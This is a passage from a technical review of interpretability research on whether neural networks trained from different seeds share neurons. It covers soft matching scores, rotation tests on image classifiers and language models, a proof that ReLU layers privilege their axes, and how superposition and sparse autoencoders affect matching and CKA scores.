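The test also needs a matching score. Of the two older scores, one-to-one matching requires layers of equal size. Semi-matching doesn't, but *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) shows that it tends to make a wide layer look similar to everything. In the paper's example, networks X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, while network Z has six neurons and contains a copy of every neuron in both. Semi-matching gives a perfect score to X and Z and to Y and Z, but a score of zero to X and Y.

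Soft matching treats the problem as one of moving goods between warehouses. Each of the $N_x$ neurons in one layer holds $1/N_x$ of the goods, and each of the $N_y$ neurons in the other must receive $1/N_y$. If $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $r_{ij}$ is their correlation, the score is

$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,r_{ij}$$

where $P$ ranges over all the non-negative plans that empty every sender and fill every receiver. X and Z now score 0.5, because half of Z has no counterpart in X. When the layers are the same size, the score is the average correlation under one-to-one matching.

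Khosla and Williams also define a distance that the same plan minimises. It is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third can't be far from each other.

The soft matching score depends on how many neurons each network has for each feature. Suppose one layer has a neuron for colour and one for shape, while the other has two identical neurons for colour and one for shape. The colour neuron in the first layer holds 1/2 of the goods, but the two colour neurons in the second must receive 2/3, so the remaining 1/6 has to come from the shape neuron. If colour and shape are uncorrelated, the score is 5/6, or 0.83. Semi-matching would give 1 in both directions. Two layers with the same kinds of neurons can therefore have a soft matching score below 1 because the proportions differ, as in the six-against-five hypothesis about the AlexNets.

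### Image classifiers after rotation

Khosla and Williams reported that the tuning of single neurons recurs above chance in deep layers of artificial and biological networks. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the work to many kinds of neural data and to deep convolutional networks trained on natural images and sounds. They found that axes were consistent between people, between artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense.

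They rotated the layers gradually. A rotation in many dimensions is a set of turns in separate planes, so they turned each plane by a fraction $\alpha$ of its full angle and tracked the score as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. To compute the score, they paired each target neuron with its most correlated partner on one part of the data and measured the correlation on the rest, so that picking the highest of many chance correlations couldn't by itself inflate the score.

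*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* reports results separately for four network designs. For each design, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla trained two networks from different seeds on ImageNet and another two on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used only each channel's value at the centre of the image. For unrotated layers, a randomly chosen position gave similar results. They compared the one-to-one matching score between the two networks before and after rotating the layer in one of them.

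They report drops of up to 202%. A score that stays positive can't fall by more than 100% of its original value, so these must be percentages of the rotated score. The last column below converts them to percentages of the original score. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest value across a network's convolutional layers.

| Network | Trained on | Original score | After rotation | Share lost |
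|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 | 9–67% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 | 3–64% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 | 18–45% |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 | 30–47% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.25–0.75 | 0.22–0.69 | 6–34% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 0.25–0.83 | 0.24–0.83 | −3–26% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.28–0.77 | 0.24–0.66 | 5–39% |
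| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 0.27–0.76 | 0.23–0.68 | 2–26% |

In the ImageNet networks, neuron axes clearly aren't arbitrary. Rotation cut the score of at least one ResNet-18 layer to a third, and the score of every VGG-19 layer by 30% or more. But many of the matches are poor. A score of 0.2 means that a typical neuron accounts for about 4% of its partner's variance.

High scores can also be misleading. After rotation, some layers still scored 0.56 to 0.83, far above the chance level for a whitened layer, which is about 0.29 even with only 64 neurons. Their activity must be concentrated in a few directions that most axes pick up. Without the rotation, an original score of 0.8 might be mistaken for strong evidence of shared neurons.

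The effect is weaker in the CIFAR-100 networks, and the rotation slightly improved the matching in at least one ResNet-50 layer. *Contravariance Theory* attributes privileged axes to the constraints of the task. That would fit a larger effect on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but the two datasets also differ in image size and number of images.

The effect doesn't require labels. A pair of ResNet-50 networks trained without labels to recognise altered versions of the same image lost 15% of their average score after rotation. In vision transformers, however, Kapoor and colleagues found no significant difference between the original and rotated axes in any layer.

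### What more freedom gains

The rotation test shows that neurons match better than arbitrary axes do, but a random rotation is a weak comparison. The best possible rotation shows how much agreement is lost by only reordering neurons. In the networks that Nelson and colleagues compared, the best rotation improved on reordering by most of the amount that an unrestricted linear map did.

Kapoor and colleagues found the same pattern in many more layers. Reordering scored lowest, rotation scored clearly higher, and a free linear map scored only modestly higher than rotation. They scored all the mappings on inputs not used for fitting, so the more flexible mappings had no guaranteed advantage. The small gain from the linear map suggests that the networks place inputs at similar distances from one another, in addition to carrying similar information. Networks from different seeds differ mostly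 in how their neurons are oriented in this shared arrangement.

Brain scans of four people who viewed the same 1,000 photographs gave a different pattern. Soft matching did nearly as well as rotation, and a free linear map did much better than both. But this doesn't show that people share individual neurons, because each point in such a scan averages over a great many neurons.

In the convolutional networks, all three scores were highest near the input and fell with depth, but training made the largest difference in the deeper layers. Compared with untrained networks, the average rotation score was 2.5 times as high in the first half of the network and almost 6 times as high in the second half. Training hardly changed how alike the first few convolutional layers were, and in some cases made them slightly less alike, because even with random weights these layers compute something close to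 a linear map of the image.

Most of the agreement under rotation appeared within the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. Kapoor and colleagues infer that shared inputs, network design and early training dynamics cause most of the convergence, and that the final solution to the task matters less. The evidence doesn't establish this, because one pass through ImageNet covers more than a million labelled images, enough for a network to learn much of the task, and the researchers did not examine what happened during that pass. They also tracked the rotation score, which ignores how neurons are oriented, so the result doesn't show when individual neurons come to match.

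The agreement also depends on the inputs used to measure it. The researchers showed the ImageNet networks 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, inverted colours and added noise. The early layers stayed about as similar, while the deeper layers became less similar. The sets that lowered accuracy most also lowered similarity most, mainly in the deeper layers. Two deep layers can therefore share a subspace on ordinary photographs but differ on sketches.

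### Why a ReLU favours its neurons

The nonlinearity is one explanation for the privileged axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) examines which transformations of a layer leave the network's accuracy unchanged. Godfrey and colleagues proved that only reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors give the same result whether applied before or after a ReLU.

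Suppose $M$ is an invertible matrix and $N$ is a matrix such that $\text{ReLU}(Mx) = N\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ for every $x$. Let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere.

Setting $x=-e_i$ makes the right-hand side zero, so column $i$ of $M$ can't contain negative numbers. Setting $x=e_i$ then shows that $M$ and $N$ have the same column $i$. This holds for every column, so $N=M$.

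For $x=e_i-t\,e_j$ with $j\neq i$ and $t>0$, the right-hand side is column $i$ of $M$, which does not depend on $t$. Entry $k$ on the left is $\text{ReLU}(M_{ki}-t\,M_{kj})$. If $M_{ki}$ and $M_{kj}$ were both positive, this entry would shrink as $t$ grew, so each row of $M$ has at most one positive entry. Because $M$ is invertible, every row and every column must have exactly one, so $M$ only reorders the coordinates and rescales them by positive factors.

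This proves that a ReLU layer has privileged axes, but not that those axes will correspond to the same features in two training runs. Each network could have its own arrangement of features that works only along its own neurons.

A ReLU can also make two networks match better along their neurons without any learning. For example, suppose a layer receives a single number $x$, drawn from a bell curve around zero, and has two neurons with random weights. If one weight is positive and the other negative, one neuron outputs the positive part of $x$ and the other outputs the size of the negative part. Any two such untrained networks match perfectly. Rotating one of them by 45 degrees turns its neurons into multiples of $x$ and of its absolute value, and the best average correlation with the other network falls to 0.69. A drop after rotation therefore shows shared learning only if it is larger in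 trained networks than in untrained ones. Kapoor and colleagues compare the matching scores of trained and untrained networks, but report the rotation test only for trained ones.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether sharing axes helps performance. They trained 180 networks of two designs on CIFAR-10 with an added objective that either raised or lowered the soft matching score between one layer and the same layer of a reference network. For every layer, networks trained to raise the score classified images more accurately than those trained to lower it, and the difference grew with the layer's depth.

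They took this as evidence that privileged axes improve performance under constraints such as a ReLU. But a network can also lower its soft matching score by moving out of the reference's subspace, which would probably hurt accuracy even if the axes didn't matter. Using a rotated copy of the reference as a second target would separate the two effects.

### Special within one network

Older studies disagreed about whether neurons are special within a single network. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most activated a neuron and those that scored highest along a random direction in the same layer. The images in each set seemed to share a theme, so the researchers concluded that meaning lies in the layer's activation space and not in individual neurons. Bau and colleagues (2017) compared each neuron's activity with image regions that people had labelled with concepts such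 as objects, materials and colours. Rotating a layer greatly reduced the number of concepts that had a matching neuron, although the rotated layer contained the same information.

Bau and colleagues' test is the stricter of the two. It requires a direction's activations to match labelled regions across a large collection of images, and random directions mostly fail it. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few images that activate a direction most. People easily find a theme in a handful of pictures, and those pictures are little evidence of how the direction responds to other images. Their result shows that random directions can look meaningful, so judging neurons by their top images is unreliable, but it doesn't show that random directions are as meaningful as neurons.

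Neither study compared seeds, and matching a listed human concept is neither necessary nor sufficient for a neuron to recur across training runs. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) examines one network at a time and doesn't use concepts. It tests whether a trained network's activations cluster around the directions that the nonlinearity distinguishes.

### The residual stream of a transformer

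The vision transformers seem to be an exception, possibly because of where Kapoor and colleagues measured them. For each piece of its input, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each component reads from this list through one weight matrix and adds its result back through another. If we replace the list $h$ with $Qh$, multiply every reading matrix by the inverse of $Q$ and multiply every writing matrix by $Q$, the components will compute what they did before. The steps that normalise the stream can restrict the choice of $Q$ somewhat, but no ReLU acts on the stream's individual numbers.

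Each block also contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which reads the stream into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinearity to each hidden neuron and writes the result back. Rotating the hidden layer would change what the nonlinearity does, so its neurons are privileged by design.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the summary entry of the residual stream at each layer. They suggest that the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that these transformers use in their MLPs, leaves more freedom to rotate. But the GELU also acts on each neuron separately and doesn't even allow rescaling, so the more likely explanation is that they measured the residual stream rather than the MLP's hidden neurons. Robinson (2025) found specialised neurons resembling those in the brain even in layers with no nonlinearity at their output, which complicates any account based on the nonlinearity alone.

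De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran the rotation test on the residual streams of 12 language models: nine transformers of various sizes and three models that use a different architecture, Mamba. They ran 627 sentences through each model and averaged the stream over most of each sentence's words. They then compared a small model, Pythia-160M, with each of the others and with a copy trained from a different seed.

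The average correlation between matched neurons was 0.27 along the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The two seeds of Pythia-160M matched better than any other pair, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their correlation by about as much as it did for the others. Sharing a design and training data evidently makes two models more alike overall, but does little to increase the advantage of the original axes over rotated ones.

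A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of a neuron's variance. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match and tested it on new sentences. It scored far higher than the original axes for every model, so most of what the models share does not lie along single neurons of the stream. They note that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in convolutional networks. An effect as small as 0.02 could also have gone undetected in the vision transformers.

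They repeated the test during training on pairs of Pythia models in five sizes, with the models in each pair differing only in seed. Before training, the original axes had an average advantage of 0.003, which was not statistically significant. By the end it had grown to 0.014, so most of the advantage arose during training. The largest increase came after about 60 billion tokens. Kapoor and colleagues had found that agreement under rotation between Pythia models peaked at around 8 to 10 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly. These results suggest that a shared arrangement of inputs forms early in language models, and that their axes slowly come into partial agreement later.

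The original axes also matched linguistic properties slightly better than rotated ones did, much as in Bau and colleagues' image classifiers. The average advantage ranged from 0.018 for grammatical correctness to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word relates to the senses. De Varda and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict these properties, and the weights were concentrated on fewer neurons with the original axes than with rotated ones.

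Since the stream can rotate almost freely, something in training must favour its axes. De Varda and colleagues point to Adam, a common training method that scales the update of each weight separately and so treats the original axes differently from rotated ones. This could make the axes special within each model, but it doesn't explain why two models would put similar features on them. To explain that, they suggest a coordinate of the stream may get its behaviour from a few MLP neurons that write strongly to it. If those neurons recur across models, the coordinate would too. They leave testing this to future work.

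## Small networks that store the same features in different neurons

Neurons in networks trained from different seeds match better than arbitrary axes do, but usually not well. Superposition might explain this. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, there may be many almost equally good ways to assign features to shared neurons. The seed would then determine which features share a neuron, so two training runs could learn exactly the same features and still have few neurons in common.

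It is hard to test whether real networks store the same features in different neurons, because nobody has a complete list of their features. In a small network trained on artificial data, researchers choose the features and can read from the weights which neurons store each one.

### Many packings with the same loss

Elhage and colleagues used such networks to show why features come to share dimensions. The input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature values, most of which are zero at any one time. The network compresses the list to $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to rebuild it:

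$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on the more important features.

If features are rare enough, most of the loss comes from inputs with a single active feature. When all features are equally important and $b$ is zero, this part of the loss is proportional to

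$$\sum_i \big(1-\|W_i\|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\text{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network stores more features at full length. The second measures interference between features. The ReLU removes negative interference, so two directions more than 90 degrees apart don't interfere when only one of the features is active. Once the number of stored features is fixed, training mainly has to spread out their directions. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of how charges that repel each other settle on a sphere. Their networks arranged features in opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

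The formula contains only lengths and angles, so rotating a whole packing leaves the loss unchanged. Swapping two features that are equally common, equally important and independent of the rest also leaves it unchanged. With three such features in two dimensions, for example, a network can store any one of them on its own axis and the other two in opposite directions along the second axis.

Rotating $h$ can change the loss once a ReLU acts on $h$ itself. When Elhage and colleagues added this ReLU, the features lined up with the neurons, and some neurons stored a single feature while others stored several. Swapping features still leaves the loss unchanged, but it can change every neuron in the layer. In this invented example, two networks store the same six features in four neurons, and each neuron outputs the sum of three features.

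| Neuron | Features in network A | Features in network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 6 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |

In both networks, each feature is stored in its own pair of neurons. Feature 1 is in neurons 1 and 2 of network A, so the next layer can read it as $\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)/2$. Features 2 to 5 cancel, and feature 6, which is in neurons 3 and 4, is subtracted, leaving $\text{ReLU}(f_1-f_6)$. This equals $f_1$ unless features 1 and 6 are active together. The next layer can read the other features the same way, but feature 2 interferes with 5, and 3 with 4. Network B works equally well, but in it feature 1 interferes with 5, 2 with 4, and 3 with 6.

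There are 720 ways to assign six features to six pairs of neurons. These fall into groups of 24 that differ only in the order of the neurons, so there are 30 different packings. If the features are independent, equally common and equally important, all 30 packings have the same loss, and half of them have no neuron in common with network A.

Experiments also suggest that very different arrangements can work equally well. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from a compressed input of 64 numbers. Different learning rates led to the same loss but very different numbers of single-feature neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features each had exactly one single-feature neuron and five had two, while at low rates many neurons responded to most of the features. The experiments varied the learning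 rate but not the seed, so they show that equally good solutions exist, but not that changing the seed leads to different ones.

Those networks had twice as many neurons as features, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the mixing. Shi, Li and colleagues describe a related finding by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that random starting weights can push several features into the same neuron even when each could have its own. Networks trained from different seeds may therefore group features differently even in layers that have enough neurons for all of them.

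### How different packings lower neuron matching

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, worked out what different packings do to a matching score. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and that each neuron is a weighted sum of them with squared weights adding up to 1. The correlation between a neuron with weights $a_k$ and a neuron with weights $b_k$ is then

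$$r = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

If the first neuron holds a single feature, it has one weight of 1 and the rest are zero. If the second mixes $n$ features equally, including that one, its weight on each is $1/\sqrt{n}$. The correlation between the two neurons is therefore $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features.

Matching can also be poor when both networks mix the same number of features per neuron. Suppose one network groups features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while the other groups them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. The neuron for (1, 2) and the neuron for (2, 3) share only feature 2. Both give it a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$, so they correlate at 0.5. More generally, two neurons that each mix $n$ features equally and share $s$ of them correlate at $s/n$. In the table above, the two neurons in each row share two of their three features and correlate at 0.67, and no other pairing has a higher correlation.

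Two networks would seldom group features the same way by chance. If each sorted 64 features into 32 random pairs, they would share only about half a pair on average. The best one-to-one matching of their neurons would score about 0.51, even though both layers contain the same 64 features. Under these assumptions, the score reaches 1 only if the two packings are identical apart from the order and signs of the neurons.

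### When the features can be recovered

Longon and colleagues also state conditions under which the features recovered from both layers match perfectly. Both layers must be weighted sums of the same features, and no input may activate more than $K$ of them. To keep different sparse inputs distinguishable, the weights must also roughly preserve length. For any combination of a few features, the squared length of the resulting activations must differ from that of the feature values by less than about 41%. An exact sparse recovery method, which finds the combination of few features that produces the observed activations, then returns the same features from both layers, except for order and sign, and their one-to-one matching score is 1. The paper states the length condition for combinations of $K$ features, but the standard theorem requires it for $2K$, because the difference between two inputs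 with $K$ active features each can involve $2K$ features.

The shifted pairs don't meet this condition. If a neuron outputs the sum of features 1 and 2, and neither feature affects any other neuron, no method can determine from the layer which of them is active. Recovering the features requires each one to have its own pattern across several neurons, as in the six-feature example.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, make this recovery the second of three steps in a wider theory. First, networks trained to classify learn the underlying features up to a linear map. Sparse recovery then separates the features. Finally, tests based on human behaviour check whether the separated features match concepts that people recognise.

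*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives some evidence that features add up in a real network. The sum of a vision transformer's activations for a picture of an elephant and for a picture of a pink ball resembled its activations for a picture containing both. Over ten further examples, the resemblance was significantly above a baseline for the activations but not for the raw pixels. Ten examples are few, and the theorem assumes something much stronger than that the activations for two objects roughly add up. It assumes that the whole layer is a weighted sum of features.

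The first two steps also don't fully fit together. The theorem behind the first step assumes that the network has as many neurons as there are features, which excludes the usual case of superposition. Klindt and colleagues list this among the theory's open questions.

Exact recovery also assumes known weights. In practice, researchers have to learn these from a trained network's activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations using a large dictionary of units called latents. In the version that Longon and colleagues used, the encoder computes a value for each latent with a linear map, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the remaining latents. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the latents need not be the features that the network uses. Klindt and colleagues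 cite a proof that such a simple encoder can't recover sparse features optimally, even when recovery is possible in principle.

### Two seeds of a toy network

To test the theory, Longon and colleagues generated about ten million inputs with 64 independent features. Each feature had a 10% chance of being active, in which case its value was a random number between 0 and 1. The most important feature counted about nine times as much as the least important. They trained networks with 8, 16 and 32 neurons to compress and rebuild these inputs, with two seeds for each size.

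The formula printed for these networks is $\hat{z} = W\,\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}z)+b$, with no ReLU at the output. Without one, superposition wouldn't help, because the outputs of a 32-neuron network would lie in a 32-dimensional space, and the network could do no better than store the 32 most important features, one per neuron. The trained 32-neuron networks stored nearly all 64 features, so the formula probably leaves out an output ReLU, unless training stopped far from the best solution.

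Longon and colleagues first checked whether networks trained from different seeds had different packings. They identified the features that both networks in a pair stored strongly, then compared each neuron's weights on these features with those of every neuron in the other network. Even the best match was below 0.5 for almost every neuron. This is the most direct evidence in the paper because it compares the packings themselves. It doesn't depend on an SAE, and unshared features can't explain the poor matches because they were left out.

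They then trained a separate SAE with 64 latents on each network and compared the soft matching score between the networks' neurons with the score between the SAEs' latents. They used inputs held out from SAE training and removed latents that never activated.

| Neurons per network | Latents compared with neurons |
|---|---|
| 8 | lower score |
| 16 | much higher score |
| 32 | much higher score, approaching 1 |

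In networks of all three sizes, the latents also resembled the true features more closely than the neurons did. Two SAEs could in principle learn similar latents that match nothing in the networks, but here the researchers knew the true features and could check.

Longon and colleagues suspect that the score fell for the 8-neuron networks because the two seeds stored few of the same features. The features may also have been harder to recover. Klindt and colleagues use a theory in which recovering $N$ features, of which at most $K$ are active, requires roughly $K\ln(N/K)$ neurons, up to a constant factor. With 6.4 of the 64 features active on average, this comes to about 15 neurons, which is more than the smallest networks have but fewer than the other two sizes have. This agreement with the results is only suggestive, because the constant is unknown and the smallest networks didn't store all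 64 features. An SAE with 64 latents also has more than it needs for a network that stores fewer features, and the extra latents may have no counterpart in the other SAE.

A larger and sparser set of units might match better even if it contained no real features. To control for this, Longon and colleagues compared the latents of a random-weight SAE on one network with those of a trained SAE on the other. This control is needed because SAEs can do well on common tests without learning much. In a 2026 experiment by Shi, Li and colleagues, SAEs whose directions had to stay near their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. But the control leaves one SAE untrained, so it can't detect agreement that arises from training both SAEs in the same way on similar data. The known features in toy networks make it possible to check for such agreement, but real networks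 offer no equivalent check.

### Two seeds of an ImageNet classifier

Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison on two kinds of ImageNet classifier, ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They trained two seeds of each, then trained one SAE on an intermediate layer and another on a deep layer of each network. They computed the scores from activations on 50,000 validation images, using the centre of the image for ResNet50 and the CLS token for the transformer.

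| Layer | Effect of latents on soft matching |
|---|---|
| ResNet50, intermediate | lower |
| ResNet50, deep | higher |
| ViT-B/16, intermediate | higher |
| ViT-B/16, deep | higher, by more than in the intermediate layer |

They argue that deeper layers represent more complex and therefore rarer features, which are better suited to superposition. In the intermediate ResNet50 layer, the neurons may already separate the features well enough that the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and didn't measure how rare the features in each layer are. They also compared only one pair of networks for each design. The error bars come from splitting the images into five parts, so they don't show how much the scores would vary with other seeds.

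The increases suggest that the networks share features that don't line up with single neurons, but this can happen without superposition. For example, the two earlier networks that represent colour and shape have no superposition and differ only by a rotation, yet a dictionary that recovered colour and shape from both would raise their matching score from 0.71 to 1.

Rotation is an especially relevant alternative for the transformer. Longon and colleagues recorded what its MLP blocks add to the residual stream, whose axes seem to be at most weakly privileged, so poor matching would be unsurprising even without superposition. Rotation is a less natural explanation for ResNet50, where a ReLU follows the layers they compared. One could test the rotation explanation by limiting the dictionary to as many latents as there are neurons. If matching improved just as much, superposition would not be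 needed to explain the increase.

Longon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe the packing inside the real networks, and that the SAEs may have constructed new representations instead of separating existing ones. Two SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different latents. This difference would normally lower the matching score, so it could hide some features that two networks share, and it makes the decrease in the intermediate ResNet50 layer hard to interpret.

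### Latents as predictors

A linear map can't always convert one packing of features into another, though it can undo a rotation. In the six-feature example, the best linear map from the neurons of network A predicts neuron 4 of network B exactly, because the sum of features 4, 5 and 6 is in network A's span. It accounts for only two thirds of the variance in each of the other three neurons. A linear map from the six features themselves would predict all four neurons perfectly, because it could add the features in whatever groups network B uses. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to CKA and regression with exact formulas, and reports that encoders trained from different seeds on identical features settle on different packings.

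Longon and colleagues tested this with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large weights. In both the toy networks and the ImageNet classifiers, one network's latents were generally better than its neurons at predicting the other network's neurons. This is what the theory predicts, but latents also outnumber neurons, and keeping only the largest values makes them nonlinear functions of the neurons, so a linear map from latents can fit relations that a linear map from neurons can't. To control for the extra width and sparsity, Longon and colleagues again included an SAE with random weights.

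They also predicted brain scans of people looking at photographs. For one person, replacing neurons with SAE latents improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer, and three other people showed similar patterns. They didn't train an SAE on the brain data, so the improvement can't come from two SAEs imposing the same structure. But it doesn't establish superposition in the classifiers, because a better set of nonlinear predictors could also produce it.

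However, Longon and colleagues got lower scores when predicting latents from latents than when predicting neurons from neurons, except in the 32-neuron toy networks. The prediction would have been perfect if both SAEs had recovered the same features exactly. The researchers suggest that the two SAEs' errors add up and that the larger dictionaries contain redundant or spurious latents.

Soft matching can improve while regression gets worse because the two methods start from different levels. A linear map between neurons can already combine many poor matches into a fairly good prediction, so there is less to gain from separating the features and more to lose from the SAE's errors. One-to-one matching between neurons is stricter and starts much lower. In the 16-neuron toy networks, the deep ResNet50 layer and both transformer layers, matching rose while regression fell. Using latents instead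 of neurons therefore narrows the gap between the two methods, but part of the narrowing comes from worse regression scores.

### Whether seeds converge on a packing

Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly influence which ones share a dimension. They also considered detecting polysemantic neurons by checking which neurons fail to recur in other networks, but this would work only if packings were random enough to differ between networks. Their networks tended to store frequently co-occurring features at right angles, so that they wouldn't interfere, and to let features that rarely occur together overlap, especially in opposite directions. In the six-feature example, if features 1 and 6 never appeared in the same input, network A would have one fewer clash, and the 30 packings would no longer be equally good. Natural images and text contain many such correlations,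 which could lead networks trained from different seeds to group features similarly.

Unequal importance can also favour one packing over another. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with five neurons and ten features, in which each feature was 25% less important than the one before. They trained 1,000 networks for each setting shown and kept the best, but typical runs often ended in similar arrangements. In the toy networks of Longon and colleagues, each feature was only about 2% to 6% less important than the one before, and the features were independent, so swapping two neighbouring features would have changed the loss very little. Their experiment shows that different seeds can lead to different packings when the data hardly favours any of them, but real data may favour some packings more strongly.

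Rotating a layer of an ImageNet classifier often lowers its match with a network trained from another seed, which is evidence that trained networks have privileged axes. Longon and colleagues point out that this may mean networks converge on the same grouping of features into neurons. But the match would also drop if each network grouped the features at random. With 64 features in 32 random pairs per network, every neuron can have a partner that shares at least one of its features, and the average correlation is about 0.5. After a random rotation, each axis would mix many features, and its best match would fall to roughly 0.25. The drop therefore shows that the neurons in both networks contain few features each, whether or not they contain the same groups.

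Testing whether the groups themselves recur would require comparing the matching score with the score for randomly regrouped features. This comparison is easy in a toy network, where the features are known, but in a real network it depends on having a reliable dictionary.

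## How superposition lowers subspace scores as well

Two networks that pack the same features differently can score low on a comparison of subspaces as well as on a comparison of neurons, as in the example with six features and four neurons. Liu and colleagues derived general formulas for the size of this effect on linear CKA, linear regression and representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that measures how similar a system's responses are for each pair of inputs and correlates these values between two systems.

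### The features drop out of the formula

Let $z$ be the list of $n$ feature values for one input. Two networks each compress $z$ into $m < n$ neurons. One computes $Az$ and the other $Bz$, where $A$ and $B$ are $m \times n$ matrices. Liu and colleagues assume that the features are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1.

CKA compares the inner products of a network's responses to pairs of inputs. For inputs with features $z$ and $z'$, the first network's inner product is $z^{\top}A^{\top}Az'$. With $G_A = A^{\top}A$ and $G_B = B^{\top}B$, averaging over many inputs leaves

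$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}(G_A)_{ij}\,(G_B)_{ij}}{\|G_A\|_F\;\|G_B\|_F}$$

where the numerator multiplies each entry of one matrix by the same entry of the other and adds up the products. The entry of $G_A$ for features $i$ and $j$ is the inner product of the directions that store them, which measures how much they interfere. CKA is therefore high if the same features interfere in both networks and low if different ones do, even when both networks store exactly the same features. With many inputs, RSA gives the same result.

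Suppose that the entries of $A$ and $B$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1. The numerator equals the sum of the squared entries of $AB^{\top}$. This matrix has $m^2$ entries, and each is a sum of $n$ independent products, so its square averages $n$ and the total is about $m^2n$. In the denominator, $AA^{\top}$ also has $m$ diagonal entries of about $n$ each, which add another $mn^2$. The result is

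$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{m^2n}{m^2n+mn^2} = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

or roughly $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The chance level for unrelated layers has the same form, with the number of inputs in place of the number of features. More inputs lower that chance level, but they don't raise this score, which is the true CKA between the two layers.

### A hundred neurons for a thousand features

With $m = 100$ and $n = 1{,}000$, CKA is only about 0.09, because interference adds more variation to the inner products than the features do. Across pairs of inputs, the inner product of the feature values has a standard deviation of about 32, the square root of 1,000. If we scale the compression to preserve inner products on average, interference adds an error with a standard deviation of about 100. The two networks have the same signal but independent errors, so their inner products correlate at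 $32^2/(32^2+100^2)$, or 0.09.

| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.09 |
| Variance explained by the best linear map | 10% |
| Correlation with the best single counterpart | 0.08 |

The last two scores are calculations for this example, not published results. Each neuron in the second network is a random direction in the 1,000-dimensional space of features. The first network's 100 neurons span only a 100-dimensional subspace, which contains on average a tenth of that neuron's squared length. The correlation between one neuron from each network is typically $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, and the highest of 100 such correlations averages about 0.08. Unlike in packings with only a few features per neuron, a random rotation wouldn't lower the highest correlation further, because the neurons are already random directions.

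Yet both networks may contain enough information to recover every feature. If at most 16 of 1,000 features are active at a time, the rule of thumb $k\ln(n/k)$ puts the number of neurons needed for recovery at about 66, up to an unknown constant factor. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 features with between 2 and 64 active at once, using 200 pairs of random matrices for each setting. All three similarity measures fell as the compression became tighter, even in the range where recovery should be possible.

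### When sharing fewer features gives a higher score

In another simulation, Liu and colleagues compared pairs of networks that each had 1,000 features and shared 70% to 100% of them. They fixed the width of one network and varied the width of the other. Some pairs with identical features scored lower than pairs that shared only some of their features.

Extending the derivation above shows how this can happen. If the networks share a fraction $u$ of their features, the numerator shrinks by that fraction, which gives

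$$\text{CKA} \approx u\sqrt{\frac{m_A}{m_A+1000}\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_B+1000}}$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the numbers of neurons. The values below are calculations for widths that the simulation covered when 5% of the features were active.

| Features shared | Neurons in A | Neurons in B | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 449 | 449 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 449 | 449 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 449 | 150 | 0.20 |

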